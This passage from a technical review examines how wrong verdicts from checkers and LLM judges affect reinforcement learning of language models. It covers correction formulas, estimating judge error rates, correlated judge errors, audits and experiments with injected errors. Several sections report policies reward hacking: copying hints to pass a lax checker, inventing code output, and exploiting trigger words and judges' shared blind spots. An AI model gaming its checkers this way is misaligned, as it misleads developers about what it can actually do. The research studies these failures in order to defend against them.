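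GRPO complicates both methods because it subtracts the group mean from the rewards and divides by the standard deviation, which undoes any uniform shift or stretch. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues therefore apply their correction after this normalization. El Mansouri and colleagues use the backward formula but divide by an estimate of the error-free standard deviation, which they get by subtracting the variance that the errors should add.

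Cai and colleagues estimate the wrong-rejection rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers a rule-based checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi put the share at about 10% of rejections. They report that when the checker wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gain over a rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points. Training on uncorrected errors also harmed abilities outside the task. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 on a set of school science questions.

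### How much accuracy the errors cost, and how much correction restored

El Mansouri and colleagues flipped correct verdicts at random while training two small models with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They then measured the models' accuracy with an error-free checker.

| Wrong acceptances / rejections | J | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
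|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 74.3% | – | 65.7% | – |
| 5% / 15% | 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 10% / 20% | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 20% / 30% | 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 30% / 40% | 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 40% / 50% | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

Accuracy fell steadily as J fell, and the size of the loss depended heavily on the model. On MATH, a harder set of problems, Qwen3-4B lost 12.8 points at a J of 0.7, while Llama-3.2-3B lost only 1.8. At a J of 0.3, Qwen3-4B lost 27.4 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2.

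The correction helped in all 16 comparisons with injected errors under Dr. GRPO, but the reason is unclear. With fixed error rates, the formula only multiplies every advantage by 1/J in Dr. GRPO, because subtracting the mean removes the shift. The optimiser, AdamW, largely compensates for the size of an update, so the multiplier should matter mainly by weakening the KL term relative to the reward. That is a small change to produce a gain of 15.5 points, the largest in the table. The corrected Llama model even beat the one trained without errors, which El Mansouri and colleagues attribute to a possible regularising effect. They didn't apply the same multiplier to error-free training, which would have been a useful comparison.

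Chance may explain some of the gains. Every experiment used one fixed random seed, but one set of results suggests how much runs can differ. Under ordinary GRPO, the backward correction alone should change nothing, because the rescaling cancels it. But with one reward model (a model trained to score responses), accuracy was 76.5% without the correction and 72.8% with it. El Mansouri and colleagues take this drop as evidence that the standard deviation needs correcting too. Their own mathematics shows that the two methods are equivalent, however, so the 3.7-point gap looks more like variation between runs. Also adjusting the standard deviation raised accuracy to 79.1%, but that gain over no correction is smaller than the 3.7-point gap.

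Some of the losses may also come from the training setup. The main experiments did not use clipping, a standard limit on how much one update can change the policy. In a shorter test on Llama-3.2-1B at a J of 0.7, clipping alone raised accuracy from 51.3% to 57.0%, nearly as much as the correction alone (58.0%), and using both raised it to 61.0%. Very tight clipping removed most of the correction's benefit, and at a J of 0.3 the correction then slightly lowered accuracy.

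With real reward models and Dr. GRPO, the correction raised GSM8K scores by 2.3 to 6.7 points. On a set of programming problems, the reward model wrongly accepted 53% of bad solutions and rejected 23% of good ones, which gives a J of 0.24. The correction added 1.5 points there for one policy and 0.1 for the other.

To estimate these rates, El Mansouri and colleagues held out a fifth of the training data and introduced mistakes into half of the correct answers, for instance by changing numbers. On GSM8K this gave 747 correct and 747 incorrect answers. By their bound, the resulting estimate of J is within 0.11 of the true value with 95% confidence, which is a relative error of up to 18% or 24% for the two mathematics reward models. The number of examples needed for a given relative error grows as 1/J², so guaranteeing an error below 10% would take about 2,500 examples of each kind at a J of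 0.59 and about 88,000 at a J of 0.1. A moderate error does limited harm, since it only makes the update somewhat too large or too small.

A bigger concern is that the rates may not describe the policy's own mistakes. The two mathematics reward models had estimated J values of 0.59 and 0.46, but the one with the higher J produced the less accurate policy in all three uncorrected comparisons. For Llama-3.2-1B, the accuracies were 52.5% with the higher-J model and 64.0% with the other. Deliberately altered numbers may be easier to spot than the policy's own mistakes, which would make the estimated J too high.

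### Where the theory stops

The claim that errors affect only speed assumes unlimited training. A real run ends after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning leaves the model less accurate. The mean-field model also ignores sampling noise, which matters more when errors have shrunk the average update. If half of responses are good and the two error rates are equal, eight rollouts with a perfect checker give about as clear a signal as 12 or 13 with a 90% accurate checker, or 50 with a 70% accurate one. The number of rollouts needed scales with 1/J², as in Angluin and Laird's bound.

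Larger groups reduce sampling noise but don't restore the size of the average update. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tested whether extra computation makes up for errors by training two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with injected errors and varying numbers of rollouts per prompt. The accuracy gap persisted even with substantially more rollouts. This is evidence against the idea that extra computation can replace judge accuracy, though it doesn't show what would happen with far more training steps.

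With KL regularisation, errors also change where training ends up, because they weaken the reward but not the KL term that opposes it. In Rad and colleagues' equation, any KL term makes training settle at a stable mixture of good and bad responses. If J is positive, the policy still ends up better than it started.

El Mansouri and colleagues derived a formula for this end point under GRPO, assuming that each training round runs to completion. For a problem that the starting model solves 20% of the time, with a KL weight of 1, the solve rate settles at about 68% with a perfect checker, 55% with a 90% accurate one and 36% with a 70% accurate one. With the weight of 0.01 used in their experiments, the formula predicts more than 99.9% even at a J of 0.1, so KL regularisation can't explain the losses they measured. The limited number of training steps and the lack of clipping are more likely causes.

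Error rates may also change as the policy does. The mean-field equation allows for this, since the direction of learning at any moment depends on J at that moment. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker without reference answers that wrongly accepted 32% of bad responses from a weak model and 83% from a stronger one. At 83%, J stays positive only if the checker rejects fewer than 17% of good responses. This checker rejected 0.6% of correct responses on the easiest quarter of problems and 49% on the hardest. These rates were not measured during training, but they suggest that judge errors can have opposite effects on different problems. A single J would not show this, and a correction that uses one pair of rates for all prompts would not account for it.

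The theory fails when errors are patterned, because bad responses no longer share one acceptance rate. Suppose a checker passes 95% of good responses and 10% of bad ones, so that J is 0.85, but always accepts one rare kind of bad response. For that kind, J is −0.05. The average J predicts steady improvement, but the rare kind earns slightly more reward on average than good responses, so training can favour it. Knowing the average error rates doesn't solve this problem. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed, even with the true rates, when the wrong labels were the model's own mistaken answers. Egashira and colleagues argue that real checkers tend to make patterned errors, so the conclusion that errors only slow training may not apply to them.

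## Estimating and combining judges whose errors are shared

To correct for a judge's errors, a developer needs to know its error rates, and measuring those rates directly requires responses with known true labels. With weak supervision, the developer can avoid the cost of labelling by running several judges on the same responses and inferring each judge's accuracy from how often they agree. Combining the judges' verdicts by vote may then give better results than any one judge alone. Both the accuracy estimates and the benefit of voting depend on how often the judges make the same mistakes.

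### Error rates from agreement alone

Suppose judges A, B and C each label the same responses as hacks or honest. Assume that each judge is equally accurate on both kinds, so its J is twice its accuracy minus one. Assume also that their errors are independent given the truth. Among hacks, a miss by one judge then makes a miss by another no more likely, and the same holds for false alarms among honest responses. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

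agreement rate of A and B = (1 + J of A × J of B) / 2

If A and B agree on 74% of responses, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the products of their J values are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves the square of A's J:

0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

Judge A therefore has a J of 0.8 and is 90% accurate. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C, without any true labels. The calculation gives only the square of each J, so the developer must also assume that the judges do better than chance. Judges that were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other just as often. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) also bases a fast weak-supervision method on comparing sources three at a time.

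Real judges have separate miss and false-alarm rates, so three judges have six unknown rates. The share of responses that are hacks is a seventh unknown. Three yes-or-no verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies must add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent numbers for the seven unknowns. Two judges provide only three numbers for five unknowns, which is too few to estimate them all.

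*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the standard way to estimate these rates. The algorithm starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each judge's error rates against that guess. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each response is a hack, giving reliable judges more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

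Ratner and colleagues fitted a similar model to labelling rules that may also abstain. They proved that with a fixed number of rules, the error shrinks as fast with more unlabelled examples as it would with more hand-labelled ones. The proof requires that the model describe the rules' errors correctly and that the rules' verdicts capture everything the example's features reveal about its true label. The second condition fails if every judge overlooks the same kind of hack, because the overlooked feature still carries information about the label.

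The method needs many more responses when hacks are rare, even if its assumptions hold. Its estimates depend on how much more often different judges flag the same response than they would by chance. This excess is proportional to h × (1 − h), where h is the share of responses that are hacks. If two judges each miss 10% of hacks and falsely flag 5% of other responses, measuring the excess with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 400 responses when 20% are hacks, and about 670,000 when 0.09% are, as in the early programming environment.

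Shared errors do more damage because they bias the estimates no matter how much data there is. Suppose all three judges are 80% accurate, but A and B share most of their mistakes and so agree on 90% of responses, while C errs independently and agrees with each of them on 68%. The calculation then estimates accuracies of 95% for A and B and 70% for C. The shared mistakes increase agreement between A and B, which raises their estimates and lowers the estimate for C, the only judge whose errors are independent. With only three judges, the developer can't detect this from the agreement rates, because three accuracies can fit three agreement rates exactly.

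Ratner and colleagues let users declare dependencies, for example that two rules are similar or that one corrects another. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned the approach into a system for sources whose accuracies and correlations are both unknown. Developers can declare a dependency only if they know it exists, and this is harder to know for language models than for short hand-written rules.

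### What voting gains and correlation removes

Voting works very well if the judges' errors are independent. Three judges that are each 80% accurate reach 89.6% by majority vote, and nine reach 98%. In the programming environment, with a solve rate of 35% and a penalty of 3.0, a judge needs a J above 0.65. A single 80% accurate judge has a J of 0.60, which is too low, but the majority vote of three has a J of 0.79.

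Correlation reduces this gain. If any two judges' errors have a correlation of r, the average of n verdicts is as noisy as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent verdicts, which is the number of effective votes. When r is 0, all n votes count in full. When r is 1, they count as one. However many judges vote, the number can't exceed 1/r, so a correlation of 0.4 limits any panel to 2.5 effective votes.

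The number of effective votes measures noise, but a panel's accuracy also depends on how its judges share errors. The table compares independent judges with judges that all get the same 9% of responses wrong and err independently on 12% of the rest. Each judge in both groups is 80% accurate, and the correlation between the errors of any two judges in the second group is 0.4.

| Number of judges | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy with a shared blind spot | Effective votes with the blind spot |
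|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 87.3% | 1.7 |
| 9 | 98.0% | 90.7% | 2.1 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90.9% | 2.5 |

A panel of nine judges that share the blind spot still has a J of about 0.81, well above the break-even threshold. But voting has removed only their independent errors, so if one kind of hack falls inside the blind spot, the whole panel misses it every time.

### Nine judges with two effective votes

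In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much a panel of nine language models shared their errors. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model judged 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses, and in RewardBench, the better of two responses. For the first three datasets, the correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators.

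To count effective votes, Kohli recorded which examples each judge got wrong, calculated the correlation between these records for all 36 pairs of judges, and put the average into the formula above. On MNLI, the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39, which gives 2.18 effective votes. A calculation that doesn't assume all pairs are about equally correlated gave 2.16.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Predicted vote if errors were independent |
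|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Five of the nine judges already provided 1.96 effective votes on MNLI, so the other four added almost nothing. Rewording the prompt or raising the sampling temperature barely changed the result, but asking the judges to reason step by step raised their average correlation to 0.46. Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 MNLI examples, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

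Some examples are hard for every judge, which produces correlated errors even if the judges have nothing else in common. Kohli's predictions allow for this by simulating independent votes separately at three levels of difficulty, based on how much the annotators disagreed. On MNLI, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the predicted and actual votes, or 13.5% with ten levels. But human disagreement may be a poor guide to what models find hard, so the real share could be larger.

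Disputed labels also account for some of the shared errors. Of the 51 MNLI examples that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of examples on which annotators disagreed most. But even on the 179 examples where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would have provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes across the three language datasets.

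None of these tasks involves detecting hacks, and Kohli notes that correlations may differ for code review. The figure of two votes therefore shouldn't be applied directly to a panel of hack detectors. It does show that using models from different companies doesn't by itself make their errors independent.

### Separating quality from shared bias

Kohli also tried alternatives to a simple majority vote. The Dawid–Skene method scored 70.7% on MNLI, below the majority vote, and 89.5% on AlphaNLI, slightly above it. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy changed almost nothing. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap to the accuracy predicted for judges with independent errors. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI.

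Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, report larger gains from modelling the cause of the correlation. In their model, a judge's score reflects the true quality of a response and also confounders, which are other features that sway several judges at once, such as length. The method has two main steps:

- It separates the pattern of correlations into direct links between particular judges and a few hidden factors that affect many judges.
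- It decides which hidden factor is quality and uses it to estimate the quality of each response.

One version, CARE-SVD, assumes that quality is the strongest shared factor. The other, CARE-Tensor, sorts the judges into three groups whose errors are independent after accounting for quality and the confounder. It then compares the groups much as the earlier example compares single judges.

Zhao and colleagues tested both versions using panels of 11 to 20 small models on six datasets with yes-or-no or preference labels. The table gives the accuracy of the combined verdicts.

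| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat both majority voting and Dawid–Skene on every dataset. CARE-SVD, another version of the same method, did worse than majority voting on three. Dawid–Skene did 15 points worse than majority voting on the two PKU datasets, as we would expect from the example with judges A, B and C if many judges share a bias. On each of six other datasets, where judges give numerical scores, CARE-SVD had the smallest average error.

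Kohli argues that no weighting scheme can get a third effective vote from judges this correlated, and that methods like CARE face the same limit because judges from one family are hardly more correlated than judges from different families. This argument is not conclusive, because the confounders in CARE are features of the response, such as length, that can affect judges from every family. In addition, the formula for effective votes describes a simple average. If one judge's scores mostly track length, subtracting them from another judge's scores can remove that bias, which a simple average can't do. Kohli didn't test CARE, and the two papers used different judges and tasks, so the size of the possible gain for strong judges is unknown.

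Gupta and Joshi point out that neither approach has been tested inside reinforcement learning. Training could undermine CARE in particular, because the policy shifts towards responses that fool the judges, and responses that fool one judge may also fool others. A shared bias could then become a stronger factor than quality. Zhao and colleagues did test six kinds of wrong answer designed to fool judges. Majority voting accepted between 44% and 67% of them. CARE-Tensor accepted none of two kinds but between 37% and 50% of the other four.

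### Errors shared outside the panel

Judges on a panel share errors on the same response. A checker can also make the same error on several rollouts of one prompt, because the answers in those rollouts often have the same form. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, used Qwen2.5-1.5B to sample 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems. The correlation between checker errors within a group was 0.53, so eight rollouts carried about as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots.

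Some of this correlation may come from the problems themselves. The checker can make few errors across all eight rollouts of an easy problem and many across those of a hard one, and Xin doesn't separate this effect from that of the answer's form. Human reviewers labelled only 5,556 of the 199,984 responses, so the estimate for the full set can't be based on their verdicts alone.

A checker's errors affect training differently when the rollouts in a group share them. If a checker wrongly rejects 10% of correct responses and its errors are independent, 57% of groups of eight correct rollouts will contain both accepted and rejected rollouts, and GRPO will push the policy in an arbitrary direction. If the checker instead accepts or rejects all eight together, every advantage is zero and the errors cause no spurious update. Shared errors do harm when a group also contains failed attempts, because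 a checker that rejects every correct response along with the failures leaves the policy nothing to learn from that problem, however many rollouts are sampled.

A judge may also share errors with the policy if both come from similar models. Kohli's results are only indirect evidence of this, because Kohli compared judges with each other and not with a policy. Pairs of judges from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for other pairs, but the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. A panel with one judge per family had even fewer effective votes, 1.93. Kohli cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 350 models and found that on some benchmarks they agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. Choosing a judge from another company may therefore do little to prevent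 shared errors. In the experiments by Wong and colleagues, Qwen3 235B judged a policy from its own family and lost more accuracy during training than GLM 5.1 did, but the two judges differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to model family.

Overlap between the judge's errors and the checker's matters more directly, because the judge is useful only against bad responses that the checker has already accepted. Suppose the checker and the judge each accept 10% of all bad responses. If their errors are independent, 1% of bad responses get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, 4.6% do, so the judge misses nearly half of the bad responses that the checker accepts. The judge's miss rate on ordinary wrong answers can therefore be far lower than its miss rate on the responses that get past the checker.

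Xin's comparison of checkers comes closest to measuring this overlap. Four rule-based checkers produced nearly identical training signals. Switching from one to another reversed the sign of at least one advantage in no more than 0.83% of groups, so adding another rule of this kind would change little. CompassVerifier-3B, a small language model that checks answers, had different weaknesses. It was right on 86.7% of answers that end with a full stop, compared with 75.0% for a rule that parses numbers, but the rule did better on short plain numbers (99.2% against 97.9%). These figures don't show how often both fail on the same response, which a developer would need to know before relying on one to back up the other.

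### The limits of the checker's own record

A monitor's errors overlap completely with the checker's when the monitor's only information about correctness comes from the checker. Moya and colleagues proved three results about such a monitor, assuming a fixed checker that accepts every correct response and may also accept some wrong ones. The monitor sees every prompt, response and verdict, and even the policy's parameters and gradients.

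The proof compares two possible worlds, one where every accepted response is correct and one where some are hacks. The checker gives the same verdicts in both, so training makes the same updates and leaves the same record, and the monitor can't distinguish them.

Knowing that hacks exist isn't enough to identify them. Suppose the two worlds now have opposite labels, so that every accepted response that is correct in one is a hack in the other. The monitor makes the same prediction about a given response in both worlds, so it is right in exactly one. Its chance of error is therefore at least 50% in at least one of the worlds.

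The swap also rules out guaranteed selective control, which Moya and colleagues define as making hacks less likely without making correct responses less likely. An update that achieves this in one world makes correct responses less likely in the other. KL regularisation doesn't provide this guarantee either. It limits how far the policy can move, which can keep hacking rare if it was rare to begin with, but it can't ensure that hacking falls. With a KL divergence of 0.02 from the starting policy, for example, the chance of a hack can rise by at most 10 percentage points.

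These limits apply to guarantees that must hold for every possible labelling, and knowledge of the task can rule some labellings out. For example, a language model that understands the problem may recognise a wrong answer. Weak supervision also relies on outside knowledge, because it assumes that judges' errors are independent given the truth. If they are not, the same ambiguity returns. When three judges all pass one kind of hack, their verdicts are the same as if those responses were honest. Treating the responses as honest also fits the independence assumption better, so the Dawid–Skene method will tend to do that and rate all three judges too highly.

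### Correcting training with audits

Audits resolve the ambiguity by revealing the true labels of some accepted responses. Moya and colleagues used them to correct the training update. Their method estimates which change to the policy's parameters would make the audited hacks more likely, then moves the parameters in the opposite direction. A projected version first removes the part of this correction that would change how often the checker accepts responses. Accepted responses are either correct or hacks, so when the projected correction reduces hacks, it increases correct responses by the same amount.

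They proved that this works if audits cover all the hacks the policy produces and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the reward for hacking. Over time, the share of accepted responses that are hacks can't settle above

D / (4 × λ × κ)

where D is an upper limit on how strongly the reward favours hacks over correct responses, λ is the strength of the correction, and κ measures how much of the correction remains after the projection. Doubling the correction's strength halves this limit.

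In the language-model experiment, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule. The checker tested only the last pair, and each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the reward. Each run sampled 320 responses over 20 rounds. The table shows average results on test problems over five runs.

| Training | Share of accepted responses audited | Correct responses | Hacks |
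|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | none | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Audit correction | 100% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction | 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Audit correction | 25% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction | 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

At 25%, the projected correction used an average of 72 audits per run. The projection sped up learning but did not improve the final result. Under full auditing, 85.0% of responses were correct after five rounds with the projection, compared with 65.6% without it.

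The conditions were favourable because the labels were exact and more than half of accepted responses were hacks at the start, so even a few audits found many hacks. If only one accepted response in 1,000 were a hack, 72 random audits would have about a 7% chance of finding any. Every accepted response also had some chance of being audited. In a separate simulation where audits could reach only a fixed set of responses, hacking remained common when that set included few of the hacks.

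### How many audits are enough

Audits can also measure a judge's J. If m is the miss rate, f is the false-alarm rate and h is the share of hacks, then estimating J to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about

1,537 × [m × (1 − m) / h + f × (1 − f) / (1 − h)]

randomly chosen responses. The factor 1,537 is (1.96 / 0.05)², from the usual normal approximation. The table applies the formula to the judge with a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate.

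| Share of hacks | Random audits needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 420 |
| 20% | 780 |
| 5% | 2,800 |
| 1% | 14,000 |
| 0.09% | 154,000 |

When hacks are rare, nearly all the effort goes into finding enough of them to estimate the miss rate. If a developer already has collections of hacks and honest responses, about 210 of each are enough. Qwen3 235B, which misses about a third of hacks, would need about 390 of each, and no judge would need more than about 770. The more cautious bound that El Mansouri and colleagues used would require about 3,500 of each. Auditing only flagged responses takes less effort but can't reveal the hacks a judge misses.

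A ready-made collection is useful only if its hacks resemble the policy's own. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring J, with a margin of error, on the policy's outputs at both the start and the end of training. The audited responses should also come from different prompts. If a developer audited all eight rollouts of each prompt, and the judge's errors were as correlated as the checker errors that Xin measured, the developer would need about 1,000 responses of each kind instead of 210.

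A judge's verdicts can replace only some of these labels. Kohli cites a proof in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of true labels needed. Even when the estimate of J is accurate, the judge can still miss a rare kind of hack. A developer must audit about 300 hacks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one example of a kind that makes up 1% of hacks.

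## Training experiments with judge errors added on purpose

Researchers can avoid audits by starting with a checker that is almost always right and deliberately corrupting its verdicts. They then know the true label of every response throughout training and can measure how much a given error reduces performance. In most of these experiments the checker's verdict is the whole reward, so mean-field theory predicts that learning will succeed whenever J is above zero.

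### Random errors across a range of J

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with GRPO, flipping unit-test verdicts at random for each rollout. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps (two passes over the problems), with no KL term. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on its first attempt.

| J | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Solved after training | Change in points |
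|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning matches the theory in every row, but the size of the last change does not. At the starting success rate, the mean-field equation predicts that a J of −0.1 moves the policy three to eight times more slowly than a J of 0.3. Instead, the policy lost almost all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that part of the discrepancy comes from responses that ran past the length limit. The training software gave these no reward, which added wrong rejections and lowered J further.

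The runs were also too short to test the claim that errors affect only the speed of learning. Accuracy was still rising when training ended, and at a J of 0.3 the policy had made at most 40% of the gain it made with correct verdicts.

Other policies have tolerated far more error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) that flipped the rewards for every answer to some of the questions. With 40% of questions flipped, J is only 0.2, yet Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. With 50% flipped, J is zero and the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

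Results for Qwen models on MATH-500 need some caution. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), completely random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One possibility is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark, since it can complete 54.6% of the problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B can complete 3.8%. Familiarity with the benchmark can't fully explain the result with 40% of questions flipped, because the same setup produced no learning at 50%. That possibility is still a reason to give more weight to experiments on other tasks.

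### Whole groups and single rollouts

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested whether it matters how errors are spread across the rollouts for a problem. They used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each. They sampled sixteen rollouts per problem and rewarded each with the share of tests it passed, after flipping 10% of test results in one of four ways. The table shows the best validation score during training, where 1 means passing every test.

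| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no added errors) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one rollout | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors shared by the whole group lowered scores by at most 1.4 points, while errors on single rollouts or single results lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most of these settings were run only once or twice, but the gap appears in both models and has a mathematical explanation.

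Flipping a whole group turns every reward r into 1 − r. This reverses the sign of each advantage but leaves its size unchanged. If a share p of groups is flipped, the average advantage is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

where A is the advantage without errors. At 10%, the update keeps 80% of its average size, and nine groups in ten contain no errors. If every rollout in a group fails, flipping the group has no effect at all, because the rewards remain equal.

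Flipping individual rewards at the same rate corrupts most groups. Suppose that rewards are pass or fail and that only one rollout in a group of sixteen passes. The checker then has a 79% chance of wrongly accepting at least one of the fifteen failures. These false passes lower the correct solution's average advantage from 3.87 to 2.28, whereas flipping whole groups lowers it only to 3.10. If all sixteen rollouts fail, the chance of at least one false pass is 81%, and the policy then learns to imitate a randomly chosen failure.

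Plesner and colleagues studied whole-group flips most thoroughly, with three to six runs of Qwen3 8B at each rate. The scores below are averages of two evaluations near the end of training.

| Groups flipped | J | Score | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.890 | – | – |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
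| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The best estimate of the loss at 30% is 2 points, but the data are compatible with a loss of more than 4. The intervals cover only variation between training runs on the same 90 validation problems, so the uncertainty for new problems is larger. At 50%, the results varied greatly between runs, and the average fell below the untrained model's score of 0.487.

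Judge errors removed about 5% of the gain from training here at a J of 0.4, but at least 60% at a J of 0.3 in the experiment by Rad and colleagues. The amount of training probably explains much of the difference. MBPP has only 374 training problems, so the policy trained on each one about 33 times, with new random flips each time, and mistakes on any one problem could average out. Training also continued after the error-free runs had levelled off, which gave the slower runs time to catch up. Neither advantage would help with a checker that makes the same mistake on a problem every time.

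Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. The policy's best score was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the checker, and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Both checkers correctly predicted more than 90% of real passes, but a smaller share of the passes predicted by the 4B model were correct. In the 4B run, the true score peaked by step 39 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the checker kept rising. With only one run per checker, the comparison can't isolate the cause, but random errors with a positive J should not make performance fall while the reward rises.

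### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues trained two small models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check the answers exactly, and training with an error-free checker raises the success rate from about 20% to about 90%. They deliberately corrupted the checker, giving each corrupted version one rule for making mistakes. Training ran for 500 steps using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table shows how often the trained models answered 500 new problems correctly.

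| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
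| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues call the three typical outcomes delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and patterned rejections mostly caused delay, in which the policy learns more slowly but ends near the same level. For example, when the checker rejected answers that contained a certain formatting mark, the policy stopped using the mark and then learned normally.

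When the checker accepted approximate answers, training plateaued because almost all rollouts ended up earning the same reward. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gave.

The two trigger words had different effects because the policies learned different behaviours along with them. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. Those rewarded for "python" wrote code and then made up its output. Rewarding the word also reinforced making up the output, and the policies' ability to do arithmetic collapsed. The same outcomes appeared with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model.

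### Why J does not predict the outcome

Egashira and colleagues found that a trigger's effect was largely determined by how often it appears before training and by its conditional advantage. Conditional advantage is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would have under a perfect checker. A positive value means that these responses tend to be better than others for the same problem.

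To test these predictors, they trained about 60 policies, each with a checker that accepted anything containing a particular three-word phrase.

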